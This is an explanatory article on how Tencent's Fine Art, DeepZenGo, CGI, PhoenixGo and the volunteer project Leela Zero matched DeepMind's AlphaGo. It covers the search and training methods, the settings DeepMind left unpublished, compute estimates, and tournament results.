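# How Other Groups Matched AlphaGo: Fine Art, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo

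## What DeepMind built and what it published

DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, built the program AlphaGo to play the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professional players in the world, four games to one. Specialists in computer games had thought a program of professional strength was at least ten years away, as Plaat recalls in *Learning to Play* (2026), his textbook on game-playing programs.

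Within about three years, four other groups had built superhuman Go programs (stronger than the best human professionals in ordinary games). The Chinese company Tencent built Fine Art, volunteers trained Leela Zero on their own computers, and a team at Facebook built ELF OpenGo. The programmer David Wu built KataGo, which learned the game on fewer than 30 graphics processors (GPUs, chips suited to the arithmetic of neural networks).

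None of these groups had DeepMind's code. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo are independent programs that replicated DeepMind's published results using the same general method as AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that DeepMind described in October 2017. How much the groups still had to work out depended on what DeepMind had put in its papers.

### The game

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, with Black going first. Stones never move, but a connected group is captured and removed when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it (players call these points liberties). Either side may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the Chinese rules, each player then scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround, so capturing matters mostly as a way to gain territory. White receives a bonus called komi, usually 7.5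 points, for going second. The half point prevents ties.

By 1997, chess programs had beaten the human world champion by searching deeply through possible continuations and scoring the resulting positions with a hand-written formula. Both methods fail in Go. Tian, Ma and colleagues note in *ELF OpenGo* (2019), the paper on Facebook's program, that a player has up to 362 choices at a turn (361 intersections and the pass) and that games run to hundreds of moves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the typical number of choices at about 250 and the number of legal positions at about 10^170. With 250 choices a turn, two moves by each side make nearly four billion sequences. Nobody managed to write a good formula for judging positions either, because a stone's value depends on which groups will survive and on influence that reaches across the board. The best programs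 before AlphaGo judged a position by playing random games from it and counting the wins, which got them no further than the level of good amateurs.

### From Fan Hui to AlphaZero

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil in London. DeepMind kept the result quiet until January 2016, when *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described the design in *Nature*. This first AlphaGo had a policy network that learned to predict experts' moves from about 28 million positions in human games, then improved by playing against copies of itself. A separate value network learned to estimate who would win. The program combined the two networks in a search, which also played quick simulated games to the end to get a second estimate of who would win from each position.

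The match against Lee Sedol followed in Seoul in March 2016. In May 2017, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, a stronger version called Master beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind's AlphaGo is retiring* quoted DeepMind as calling the Wuzhen meeting its "final match event with AlphaGo". *Google's AlphaGo A.I. Retires After Dominating Humanity's Best Players* (Morris, 2017) reported that week that the team still planned to publish one more paper.

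That paper appeared in October 2017 and described a different program, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games. It had one network instead of AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks, did not play simulated games to the end, and took only the stones on the board as input. Silver and Hassabis (2017) reported in DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, that after three days of training the program beat the version that had beaten Lee Sedol by 100 games to nil. After 40 days it was stronger than Master.

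AlphaZero came less than two months later, in the December 2017 preprint *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). It kept the design of AlphaGo Zero, removed the parts that relied on special features of Go, and used the same procedure to learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well. One of the removed parts relied on symmetry. A Go position means the same thing when the board is rotated or mirrored, so AlphaGo Zero could turn one training example into eight, which is not possible in chess. AlphaZero still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days at Go, by 60 games to 40.

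### How AlphaGo Zero learns

The network trains in a loop. It plays games against itself with the help of a search and trains on those games, and the improved network then plays the next ones.

The network takes the board as a stack of 17 grids. Sixteen mark where each side's stones stood in the last eight positions, and the last one shows whose turn it is. The network outputs a policy, which is a probability for each of the 362 possible moves, and a value, which is a number between −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and +1 (a certain win). At the start of training the network's weights are random, so both outputs are noise.

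Before each move, the program runs a tree search. The tree starts with only the current position and grows by one position at a time, in steps called playouts. Each playout starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates this new position, and the program includes that value in the running average for every move on the path to it. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 playouts for each move of its self-play games.

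A rule called PUCT decides which way a playout goes at each fork. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper on KataGo, writes it out in full. In slightly different letters, each possible move *a* gets the score

score(a) = V(a) + k × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

and the playout takes the move with the highest score. V(a) is the average value of the positions that the search has so far seen after the move, P(a) is the probability that the network's policy gave it, and N(a) is the number of playouts that have already gone through it. N is the total over all moves in that position. The constant k sets how much the search explores. So a move scores well if it has done well so far, or if the network likes it and the search has hardly looked at it yet. The second part shrinks with every visit.

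Suppose that 100 playouts have gone through a position, that k is 1.5, and that two moves lead the rest. Move A has had 59 playouts, with an average value of 0.12 (roughly a 56% chance of winning), and its policy probability is 40%. Move B has had 9 playouts, its average is 0.08 and its probability is 10%. Then

A: 0.12 + 1.5 × 0.40 × 10 / 60 = 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22

B: 0.08 + 1.5 × 0.10 × 10 / 10 = 0.08 + 0.15 = 0.23

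and the next playout goes to B, although A is ahead on both policy and value. If that playout returns another 0.08, B's score drops to about 0.217 and A, at a little over 0.220, gets the following one. But if it turns up something good for the player, say a value of 0.48, B's average climbs to 0.12, its score to about 0.26, and the search goes on looking at B.

After the 1,600 playouts, the program counts how many went to each move. For the first 30 moves of a self-play game, it picks a move at random in proportion to those counts, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the move with the most playouts. It also adds random noise to the policy at the current position, so that the search sometimes examines a move to which the network gave a low probability.

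At the end of the game the rules settle who won. Each position in the game now has two labels attached to it: the shares of playouts that the search gave to each move, written π, and the final result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. These are the targets for training. The network, shown the position again, should produce a policy **p** close to π and a value v close to z. A single number, the loss, measures how far off it is:

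loss = (z − v)² − π · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value. A predicted value of 0.2 gives an error of 0.64 if the player won the game and 1.44 if the player lost. The second term compares the two sets of move probabilities. In the simplest case, where the search sent every playout to one move, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave that move, which comes to 2.3 for a probability of 10% and 0.5 for 60%. The last term, a small penalty on large weights (θ stands for all the weights in the network), discourages the network from memorising particular games. Each training step draws 2,048 positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss.

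The network can improve by learning from its own search because the search plays better than the network does alone. The network learns to predict immediately what the search needed 1,600 playouts to find, and a search with the better network then looks further ahead. Training also needs some true information to start from, which the rules supply. With a random network the search is random too, as Tian and colleagues point out, except in the last few moves of a game, where it reaches finished positions and can use the actual score.

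AlphaGo Zero used a test to keep weaker networks from generating its self-play games. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the one then generating the self-play games and replaced it only if it won at least 55%. A network that was only equally strong would pass by luck about one time in forty, but the test made the rest of the system wait. AlphaZero dropped the test and generated games with the latest weights as soon as they were available.

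Plaat reports that the three-day run consisted of 4.9 million games. Assuming 200 moves a game, that is about a billion moves and roughly 1.6 trillion playouts, nearly all of which require a network evaluation. This is why self-play costs much more than adjusting the weights.

### Measuring strength and compute

Programmers compare Go programs on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. Only differences on it mean anything. A player who is D points ahead should win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the games: 64% for a lead of 100 points, 76% for 200, 91% for 400. (The AlphaZero preprint prints the formula with *e* in place of 10, which would turn the 64% into 56%. DeepMind's results fit the usual form. It rated the 40-day AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and Master at 4,858, a gap that predicts 87% wins, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 games out of 100.)

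Tian and colleagues call ratings inflated when they come from a program's games against its own earlier versions. Such a rating rises whenever a new network beats the one just before it, even if the new network does no better against older ones. Comparing versions at shorter intervals raises the rating further.

Strength also depends on how much a program searches before each move, usually measured in playouts. The same network plays at quite different strengths with 1,600 playouts per move and with 80,000. DeepMind calls playouts "simulations", and other papers use "visits" or "rollouts", but in the first AlphaGo "rollout" meant one of the quick simulated games.

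A network's size is written as blocks × channels. A block is a group of layers, so the number of blocks is the network's depth. Channels are the separate patterns that each layer can track at every point of the board. AlphaGo Zero used a 20x256 network for its three-day run and a 40x256 network for its 40-day run. The computation needed to evaluate one position grows roughly as blocks times channels squared, so a 20x256 network needs about eight times as much as a 10x128 one.

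The unit of training compute here is the GPU-year, which is one graphics processor running for a year. A hundred GPUs running for 73 days use 20 GPU-years. DeepMind mostly used its parent company's own chips, called TPUs. There is no fixed conversion between GPUs and TPUs, so any total in GPU-years or TPU-years has to include the type of chip. Tian and colleagues cite a December 2018 benchmark in which one TPU did about as much work as eight V100s, a fast Nvidia GPU of the time. In their own self-play, however, one V100 ran at about half the speed of one of DeepMind's TPU workers.

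### What a follower had to work with

The papers describe the network architecture, the loss, the search method and most of the numerical settings. Plaat judges them detailed enough for other researchers to build their own versions. DeepMind also released records of AlphaGo Zero's games. Perhaps the most useful thing other groups learned was that the method works. Before October 2017, nobody outside the company could be sure that a program starting from random play would surpass professionals rather than stall at amateur level. Afterwards, developers whose programs stalled could assume that the fault was in their code or settings, and keep looking for it.

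The gaps are easiest to see in a list that Tian and colleagues drew up when they rebuilt the system. They put a question mark wherever DeepMind's papers left a setting open or ambiguous. These are the main entries:

| Setting | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Playouts per move in self-play | 1,600 | 800 |
| Positions per training step | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Recent games kept for training | 500,000 | ? |
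| Exploration constant (k above) | ? | ? |
| Virtual loss constant | ? | ? |
| Test for a new network | 55% wins | none |
| Chips for self-play | ? | 5,000 TPUs |
| Chips for training | 64 GPUs | 64 TPUs |

Virtual loss is a temporary penalty that stops parallel threads of one search from all following the same path. The exploration constant matters much more than this detail, because the search misses good moves if the value is too low and becomes shallow if it is too high. Facebook's team had to find a workable value by experiment.

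Even where DeepMind's papers gave a number for a setting, they often didn't explain why it was chosen. *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games* (2020), a study that varied the settings of a small AlphaZero-style program, makes this criticism. It also found that minimising the plain sum of policy and value errors, as DeepMind did, was usually not the best choice on small games. That result may not hold for full-sized Go, but it does mean that a group copying DeepMind's settings could not tell which of them mattered.

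The largest gap in the table is the amount of hardware used to train AlphaGo Zero. Tian and colleagues cite a speed of 2.5 moves per second for one self-play worker, so playing a billion moves in three days would have needed roughly 1,500 workers. This estimate relies on a guess of 200 moves a game, but a group planning its budget in late 2017 had little else to go on until the AlphaZero preprint reported that AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs.

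DeepMind released neither the code nor the trained networks. Other groups could not download the finished player and study it, so they had to repeat all of the training. DeepMind had also retired AlphaGo, so no one could play a copy against the original. Comparisons of their strength have had to rely on games against human professionals or other programs.

In December 2018, fourteen months after the AlphaGo Zero paper, a member of DeepMind's AlphaZero project posted a list of settings that included some of the missing numbers in *Alphazero news*, a thread on a computer-chess forum. The list gave the exploration constant, which starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with the number of playouts, and the number of recent games kept for training, one million. The preprint gives the initial learning rate, which sets the size of the first adjustments to the weights, as 0.2 for all three games, but according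 to the forum post, the run for Go started at 0.02.

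## Fine Art and the other company programs

At least two companies set out to copy AlphaGo before it played Lee Sedol. At Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, the idea of a Go program came up on 28 January 2016, the date of the *Nature* issue with DeepMind's first AlphaGo paper. The Japanese media company Dwango launched its project on 1 March, eight days before the match began, as the engineering site fabcross for エンジニア reported in *Zenに関するおすすめ記事*. Until the AlphaGo Zero paper came out in October 2017, these companies could follow only the first design, which learned from human games.

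### What the first design cost to rebuild

The first AlphaGo had more parts than AlphaGo Zero, but it needed far less computation for self-play. *ディープラーニングを用いたコンピュータ囲碁* (Ito and Muramatsu [伊藤 and 村松], 2016), a Japanese article on the *Nature* paper, notes that DeepMind began by training the policy network on 160,000 games by strong players on an online server. The training took three weeks on 50 GPUs, or about 2.9 GPU-years, and the trained network predicted the expert's move 57% of the time.

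CGI, a university program from Taiwan, gives the best idea of how much computing a rebuild took, because its developers published their figures. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a policy network that predicted 56% of experts' moves on the same server. (Neither Wu is David Wu, who wrote KataGo.) After a round of self-play training, the network played 30 million games against itself to produce data for the value network. That took about three weeks on four GTX 980 Ti gaming GPUs. Training the value network took another two weeks on the same GPUs. The total is about 0.4 GPU-years, not counting the policy network's training.

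These games took little compute because the network picked each move directly, without a search. At 200 moves a game, 30 million games need about six billion network evaluations, compared with roughly 1.6 trillion for AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. But a network plays much worse without search, and the value network has to learn from those games.

### Fine Art

Much of what outsiders know about how Tencent built Fine Art (绝艺, or *Jueyi*) comes from an interview that its team leader, Liu Yongsheng, gave to Synced (2017), an AI news site. On that January day a Tencent vice-president, Yao Xing, asked Liu over the company's messenger whether he felt confident about building a Go program, and suggested chess as an easier start. Liu knew little about the subject and spent the New Year holiday reading up on it. (This may be why other accounts, such as the one that DBW (2017) relayed from the Chinese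 outlet The Paper, put the start in February.)

By 4 March Liu had a demo that played at about 5 kyu, the level of a mid-ranking amateur. As amateurs improve, they move down through the kyu grades to 1 kyu, then up through the dan grades. Professionals have a separate dan scale that ends at 9. Tencent assembled a team at the end of March. The program passed amateur 6 dan by the end of June and beat its first professional on 23 August, on Tencent's Go server, Fox. In November it beat the world champion Jiang Weijie, split two games with Ke Jie and won five of six against Park Junghwan, South Korea's top player. Tencent went from having no Go program to professional strength in about ten months.

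By 9 March 2017, Fine Art had won 406 of its 534 games on Fox (76%), including games played by weaker versions in 2016. From mid-February on, it won about 90% of its games against national and world champions. These were casual games on Tencent's server, and professionals may experiment more online than in tournaments. Still, the results strongly suggest that the program had overtaken the best humans.

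Even so, AlphaGo was well ahead. By early January 2017 it had won all 60 of its online games, as Yu (2017) noted in an article on Fine Art. A program that wins 90% of its games would win 60 in a row about once in 550 tries.

Fine Art's first big tournament was the UEC Cup, an annual contest for Go programs at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo. On 18 and 19 March 2017 it won all eleven of its games, beating Dwango's program, DeepZenGo, in the final. DeepMind had declined an invitation to take part.

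A week later both finalists played Ichiriki Ryo, a rising 7-dan professional, in the Densei-sen, a yearly event in which the cup's two best programs faced a human. According to CWI's *Densei matches*, the programs took a handicap of three or four stones, placed on the board before the professional's first move, in every game from 2013 to 2016, and won four of the eight. In 2017 they played without a handicap and both won, Fine Art in 157 moves. Power (2017), in *The Power Report*, observed that Fine Art could have won by a wide margin near the end by winning a capturing race. It instead played a small move that was enough to win. A value network trained only on wins and losses learns no preference for a fifty-point win over a half-point win.

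Liu told Synced that the architecture "more or less follows" the *Nature* paper, including the training on human games and self-play. The 13-member team claimed to have made the value network more accurate and to have found ways to generate better self-play games, a weakness of the first design. Professionals, including the 9-dan player Luo Xihe, checked the program's games for mistakes. Liu said that Fine Art used less hardware than DeepMind had published. DeepMind's figure for the version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines was 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, so Fine Art could still have used a lot.

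### DeepZenGo and CGI

Dwango, unlike Tencent, started with a strong program. DeepZenGo grew out of Zen, which Yoji Ojima and Hideki Kato had been developing for years. The University of Tokyo's Matsuo Lab helped with the deep learning. According to the forum thread *Deep Zen Go*, the team estimated that AlphaGo was 500 Elo points stronger than Zen, a gap at which Zen would win about one game in twenty. The developers expected to gain 400 points from better pattern recognition and 200 from other changes.

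In November 2016 DeepZenGo won one of three games without a handicap against the veteran champion Cho Chikun. The rules, which the Nihon Ki-in announced in *History of Topics 2017*, gave each side two hours. In the same month Fine Art was beating Park Junghwan online. The conditions were too different for a close comparison, but Zen's long head start had not put Dwango visibly ahead of a team that had never written a Go program before Fine Art. Hardware may be part of the reason. *Games from 10th UEC Cup* quotes a message from Kato reporting that DeepZenGo played the cup on a single server with four Titan X GPUs and was "easily beaten".

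DeepZenGo also lost a game to the Chinese professional Mi Yuting in March 2017, and the loss exposed a flaw in the published design. Its value network had learned from games with a komi of 7.5 points, but the tournament used 6.5. If Black finishes exactly seven points ahead on the board, Black wins with a komi of 6.5 and loses with 7.5. Wu and colleagues found that only 0.78% of the 6.5-komi games in their collection ended this way, but the game against Mi did. As a patch, one of DeepZenGo's developers proposed setting the komi to 5.5 in the quick simulated games that the search ran. The search averaged the results of those games with the network's estimate, so the average komi would be about 6.5.

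CGI's developers gave its network 41 value outputs, one for each komi from −12.5 to 27.5. A game that Black finishes seven points ahead counts as a win at every komi below 7 and as a loss at every komi above it, so the network learns from the margin as well as the result. They also trained it to predict who would own each point at the end of the game. With both additions, CGI won 67.6% of 500 games against a version with the plain value network, a gain of nearly 130 Elo points. KataGo's training later used score and ownership as well.

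The extra outputs also helped in handicap games. A program that gives its opponent three stones starts so far behind that nearly every move looks like a loss, which leaves it little basis for choosing among them. CGI could look up the komi that would make the position roughly even and play as if that were the actual komi. This raised its win rate from 30% to 42% when it gave three stones to an older version of itself.

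In August 2017 all three programs entered the first World AI Go Open in China. The forum thread *The 1st World AI Go Open 2017* (kris, 2017) reports that CGI beat both DeepZenGo and Fine Art in the preliminary rounds, and Fine Art beat DeepZenGo. In the knockout the next day, DeepZenGo beat Fine Art and then CGI to win the title. DeepZenGo therefore had two wins and two losses against the other two programs, while CGI, the runner-up, had two wins and one loss. CGI's results showed that a university group could compete with Tencent, but the event did not establish which program was strongest.

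### A paper and a demonstration

All of this happened before the AlphaGo Zero paper and without DeepMind's code. Fine Art, DeepZenGo and CGI show that one paper and the knowledge that the method worked were enough. It is harder to tell how far DeepMind's papers alone would have taken the later open programs, because they could also use one another's code, networks and game records. The timing suggests that AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui was enough to convince the companies to begin, although Tencent assembled its team only after the match against Lee Sedol.

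In May 2017 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that Fine Art and DeepZenGo had reached about 9-dan level with similar techniques. The American Go E-Journal reported that he expected other companies to learn from DeepMind's next paper too.

The followers had other help. Tree search was ten years old, and researchers had already published networks that predicted experts' moves in 2014 and 2015. Ito and Muramatsu recall that the *Nature* paper surprised specialists with a network that could judge a position. Anyone who already knew the field therefore had one large idea to add, and the paper explained how to train such a network. The companies also talked to each other; Matsuo Lab mentions technical exchanges with Tencent's lab on Go software. Tencent also owned a Go server where it could test its program against many professionals, an advantage few other groups had.

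### After AlphaGo Zero

In December 2017 Fine Art beat DeepZenGo in the final of the AI Ryusei, a tournament in Japan. It had played handicap games on Fox earlier that year. The forum thread *FineArt playing on Fox with 2-4 Handicaps* gives its record against 9-dan players there as 68 wins and 22 losses on one account and 19 wins and 12 losses on another. The International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P* reports that after an upgrade on 10 January 2018, the program won 30 of 34 games against professionals who took a two-stone handicap. One of those wins was against Ke Jie, in 77 moves, on 17 January.

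The size of such a handicap depends on the komi, which is normally only half a point when White gives stones. The professional Li Qincheng took two stones and beat Fine Art in November 2018, but Black apparently still gave 7.5 points, according to a post in *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT* (2018), so his advantage was smaller than the usual two stones.

Fine Art's upgrade came less than three months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. Tencent has not disclosed whether the program had switched to the paper's new method by then, so it would be wrong to credit the January results to the first AlphaGo design.

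Another team at Tencent, a few engineers who worked on machine translation for WeChat, built PhoenixGo from the AlphaGo Zero paper alongside their main job, as Li and Lu (李 and 路, 2018) describe in *微信团队开源围棋AI技术PhoenixGo,复现AlphaGo Zero论文*. They ran self-play on WeChat's servers when these were idle. There were thousands of these machines, with ordinary processors rather than GPUs, according to the team's account in BestHub's *How PhoenixGo Turned AlphaGo Zero into a Champion AI Using Cloud Resources*. PhoenixGo was playing professionals on Fox by the end of January 2018, a little over three months after the paper, and by the end of April it had won more than 200 games in a row.

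At a tournament for eight programs in Fuzhou on 27 and 28 April, PhoenixGo beat Fine Art in the final, and the volunteer project Leela Zero came third. A poster in *Another Go AI Opensourced* (2018) had thought Fine Art a bit stronger, since it was giving professionals larger handicaps. Short tournaments are a poor test of which program is stronger, as the World AI Go Open had shown.

Tencent released PhoenixGo on 11 May 2018. TechNode (2018) reported that anyone could download the game-playing engine and its trained network, and that the program played at professional level on a single GPU. Users could study PhoenixGo's play but would have had to build the training system themselves.

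By then China had a third program of this class, Golaxy. It beat Ke Jie in Fuzhou on 27 April, the first day of the tournament there. Pandaily's *Another Win for Robots* (2018) reports that he resigned at move 145. Golaxy also won the second World AI Go Open that year.

### What stayed closed

Fine Art remained closed, and Tencent never published the papers on its technical details and data that Liu had promised in March 2017. The size of its networks, the number of games it learned from, the chips and time used to train it, and its new self-play methods are unknown. Nobody can work out what Fine Art cost, or check how much of its strength came from better ideas and how much from Tencent's computing power.

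The Japanese professional Hirofumi Ohashi (大橋, 2019) writes in a computing magazine article, *人間×AI 人を超えた先にあるもの*, that Tencent worked with the Chinese Go association and that only top Chinese players could use Fine Art. Japanese and Korean professionals studied with Leela Zero and Facebook's ELF OpenGo, which were free. Ohashi put Fine Art's win rate against those two programs at over 90%, so a Chinese player could prepare an answer to whatever moves they recommended.

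Ohashi was also a technical adviser to a Japanese project that aimed to build the world's best Go program, so he had a reason to stress the gap. Results from the third World AI Go Open, in August 2019, support the ranking, though not the exact figure. Fine Art beat Golaxy 4–1 in the final, the American Go E-Journal reported, and Leela Zero finished fourth.

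## Leela Zero: training on volunteers' computers

Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian electronics engineer, wrote Leela Zero as a hobby, and hundreds of volunteers supplied the computing power. Unlike Tencent, he published the code, the networks and the games they were trained on. He released the code on 25 October 2017, six days after the AlphaGo Zero paper came out.

Pascutto could be this quick because he already had a Go program called Leela. In a history preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *Leela*, he dates it to 2006 or 2007, when tree search first made Go programs respectable. After DeepMind and a group in Edinburgh showed in 2014 that neural networks could predict good moves, he added one to Leela, partly to teach himself GPU programming. Leela Zero grew out of that code. Pascutto barely played Go himself, and he put his old strength at 15 to 20 kyu, not far above a beginner.

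### The estimate of 1,700 years

Before releasing anything, Pascutto worked out what a repeat of DeepMind's training would take. Pascutto (2017), in *Zero performance*, a thread on a mailing list for Go programmers, describes how he rebuilt the 40-block network and timed it on a GTX 1080 Ti, one of the best gaming cards of the day. The 1,600 evaluations for one self-play move took 9.3 seconds. DeepMind's paper gave 0.4 seconds. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run had produced 29 million games, so at 200 moves a game

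29 million × 200 × 9.3 seconds ≈ 54 billion seconds ≈ 1,700 years.

He was thinking of asking for volunteers, but expected about ten, or 80 with a lot of luck. With that many, the work would still take 20 to 170 years. He asked the list to tell him that he had missed a factor of 100 somewhere.

Other members suggested starting smaller. Álvaro Begué proposed a 20x128 network, which needs about an eighth of the computation. Pascutto added that 400 playouts a move might do instead of 1,600, for another factor of four. Together these changes would cut 1,700 years to about 53, or a little over five with ten volunteers, and he thought ten people could get some results within a few months. Starting small would waste little, because a larger network could later learn from the games the small one had played.

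### Why self-play can be split up

Self-play suits home computers because each game depends only on the network, so computers playing different games never need to exchange anything. The client, the program a volunteer runs, downloads the network once and can then play game after game with it. Even the 40x256 network has only about 47 million weights, or just under 200 megabytes at four bytes a weight.

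The finished games are much smaller. Leela Zero's README, the project's page of instructions, shows that the program saves each position as the network's input and its two training targets. Each position takes a few kilobytes of text, so a whole game takes roughly a megabyte at most before compression. At DeepMind's settings, Pascutto's graphics card would have needed half an hour to produce one game.

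Games that arrive late do little harm, because the training program draws on several hundred thousand recent games, many of them from earlier networks. A slow computer still using yesterday's network can therefore contribute, and if a volunteer switches a computer off, the project loses only an unfinished game.

Training the network is much harder to spread over the internet. In the usual method, each chip takes some of the positions in a training step and calculates how every weight should change. The chips must then average their results before any of them can start the next step. For a 40x256 network, each chip sends out 47 million numbers per step, which would take about 75 seconds on a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second. Pascutto's card could complete the whole step alone, with all 2,048 positions, in 16 seconds. Volunteers' computers would have spent most of their time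 waiting. Data centres join their chips with very fast links to avoid this delay.

Leela Zero could keep its training in one place and leave self-play to volunteers because learning from a position takes much less computation than generating one. According to Pascutto's timings, the card could train on 128 positions a second but needed 9.3 seconds to generate a single new position by self-play, about 1,200 times as long as it took to train on one.

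### One cycle

A volunteer with a reasonably recent graphics card downloaded the client and started it. The client connected to the project's server, fetched the best network so far and played games in the background, uploading each one as it finished. The volunteer could stop it by closing the window. People without a suitable card could follow instructions for running the client on a cloud company's free trial.

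According to the Leela Zero FAQ, self-play used 3,200 playouts a move, twice as many as AlphaGo Zero used, with random noise added in the same way. The server collected the games, and the training program used them to produce a candidate network. The clients then played test games between the candidate and the current best network. If the candidate did well enough, the server promoted it, and the clients downloaded it for their next self-play games.

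DeepMind's fixed test of 400 games would have taken eight and a half days on Pascutto's card, compared with four and a half hours for the 1,000 training steps before it. Leela Zero instead used a sequential test, which can stop a match as soon as the result is clear. In the usual form of this test, the server calculates the probability of the results so far if the candidate really wins 55% of its games, and divides it by their probability if the two networks are equally strong. Each win multiplies this ratio by 0.55/0.50, or 1.1, and each loss by 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. The candidate passes when the ratio reaches 19 (95% against 5%) and fails when it drops to 1/19.

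A candidate that loses every game is rejected after 28 games, while a close match can run to several hundred. 361points' *Facebook ELF Influence On LeelaZero Opening Patterns* records a promotion in May 2018 by 231 wins to 180. That score gives a likelihood ratio of about 21, just above the threshold for promotion.

In most other respects Leela Zero followed the AlphaGo Zero paper closely, with one small change to correct a flaw in the network's input. The network treats everything beyond the edge of the board as zeros. In DeepMind's design, the grid that shows whose turn it is contains all ones for Black and all zeros for White, so the edge stands out on that grid only when Black is to move. Leela Zero adds a second grid that contains ones when White is to move.

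### From random moves to professionals

Volunteers began running self-play games on 10 November 2017 with a 1x8 network (one block, eight channels), about as small as such a network can be. Computation per position scales roughly with the number of blocks times the square of the number of channels, so the project's final 40x256 network needs some 40,000 times as much, though the rule is less accurate for very small networks. Some games lasted only two moves because Black passed at random and White, who was ahead by the komi, also passed and won.

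Far more people joined than Pascutto had expected. In the European Go Federation's May 2018 interview, *Gian-Carlo Pascutto*, he said that generally more than 500 people were running the client. SHINE's *Belgian reinvents Leela Zero and upsets Chinese professionals as go gets overhaul* reports that about 500 people connected each day, with never fewer than 200 at once. The forum user Uberdude wrote in *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights* that they had played about 7 million games by early May 2018. That total averages about 40,000 games a day and exceeds the 4.9 million in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, though many of Leela Zero's games came from much smaller networks.

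Pascutto told the reporter that the project was "probably several hundred times slower" than AlphaZero's training. He equated each of DeepMind's 5,000 TPUs with four high-end graphics cards, for a total of 20,000 cards. A few hundred volunteers with such cards would have been only 40 to 100 times slower, so he presumably assumed that most volunteers had weaker ones. The comparison is rough anyway, since Leela Chess Zero (2018), the sister project for chess, equated one TPU with ten GTX 1080 Ti cards.

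Leela Zero's first well-documented win over a professional came on 15 March 2018, against the 3-dan player Hajin Lee. Bonobo (2018) had announced the game in *Hajin Lee (Haylee) vs. Leela Zero, March 15, 21:00 UTC, OGS* and listed the hardware as a workstation with four GTX 1080 cards. Another user in the thread said the program took about ten seconds a move and estimated that a single GTX 1080 Ti would play as well with 30 seconds a move. The win came five months after the AlphaGo Zero paper and four months after the first volunteers joined.

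In early April, Leela Zero beat Chinese professionals on the Go platform Yike Weiqi, as Xinhua's *One man's Go program looks to remake AlphaGo Zero* (2018) reported on the 9th. It beat national champions but also made some mistakes that would embarrass an amateur. Pascutto said such weaknesses were more pronounced in a program without human knowledge to correct them. By late May he was sure that Leela Zero had surpassed humans. The casual online games reported that spring make this plausible, but they are weaker evidence than a formal match would have been.

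### What slowed it down

Wu found that bugs had slowed learning in the first 10% to 15% of the run. In *Leela Zero Stuck*, a forum thread from that winter, Aram (2018) blamed one of these bugs for very slow progress over the first 800,000 games. Bugs are hard to spot in this kind of training because a faulty program still improves a little, and nobody knows how fast a correct one would improve. Aram thought the project was wise to start with a small network, since the same mistakes would have wasted far more computing time on a large one.

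Starting with a small network had a drawback, because a network of a given size eventually stops improving. This was hard to distinguish from a bug or a run of bad luck, so the developers had to decide each time whether to wait, change the settings or move to a larger network. Part of the limit comes from depth. Each layer before the final ones passes information only one point across the board. A six-block network, the size in the README's training example, has 13 of these layers, so a stone in one corner can't affect how the network evaluates the opposite corner until the final layers. This matters for tactics that span the whole board, such as ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across it. Leela Zero still misread some ladders in 2018.

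Each increase in the network's size also meant that every game took more computation. Doubling the depth from 20 blocks to 40 roughly halves the number of games that the same computers can play. A company could have added machines, but Leela Zero depended on how many people happened to be running the client that week. Leela Zero took more than a year to reach top levels, as Wu wrote in a post about KataGo.

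### Games from Facebook's network

On 2 May 2018 Facebook released ELF OpenGo, including both the code and the trained network (Tian and Zitnick, 2018, *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*). In Facebook's tests it beat Leela Zero by 980 games to 18. Both projects had followed the same paper, so their networks had nearly the same structure, and within days someone had converted Facebook's network to Leela Zero's format. The first conversion was faulty, and the Leela Zero project cancelled the test match after the converted network started losing badly. A working version then beat Leela Zero's best network 402 to 29, a gap of about 460 Elo points.

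The project now had a much better player than its own, running on the same clients. Wu reports that Leela Zero trained at various points on games generated with Facebook's networks, and that this probably made it learn faster. The training program needs only positions, playout shares and results, which can come from any network. A stronger network gives better data because its search finds better moves and blunders decide fewer of its games.

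It is hard to tell when the borrowed games began to have an effect. In two further matches that month, Facebook's network won 94% and then 89% of its games against newer Leela Zero networks. The drop could be ordinary progress or an early result of the new data. 361points also noticed a change of style. For a long time Leela Zero had often invaded the corner early by playing on the 3-3 point, underneath an opponent's stone. In the network promoted by 231 to 180, this fell from the most common corner pattern to the tenth most common. The study's author did not know whether the project was training on ELF games, and so left open whether Facebook's network had caused the change.

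AlphaGo Zero had learned only from its own games, starting from random play. Leela Zero did the same until May 2018, so its wins over Hajin Lee and the Chinese professionals count as an independent replication, at least up to the strength it had then. Its later networks learned partly from a program that Facebook had trained on 2,000 GPUs for two weeks, so they aren't evidence of how strong volunteers alone would have made Leela Zero, or how long they would have needed.

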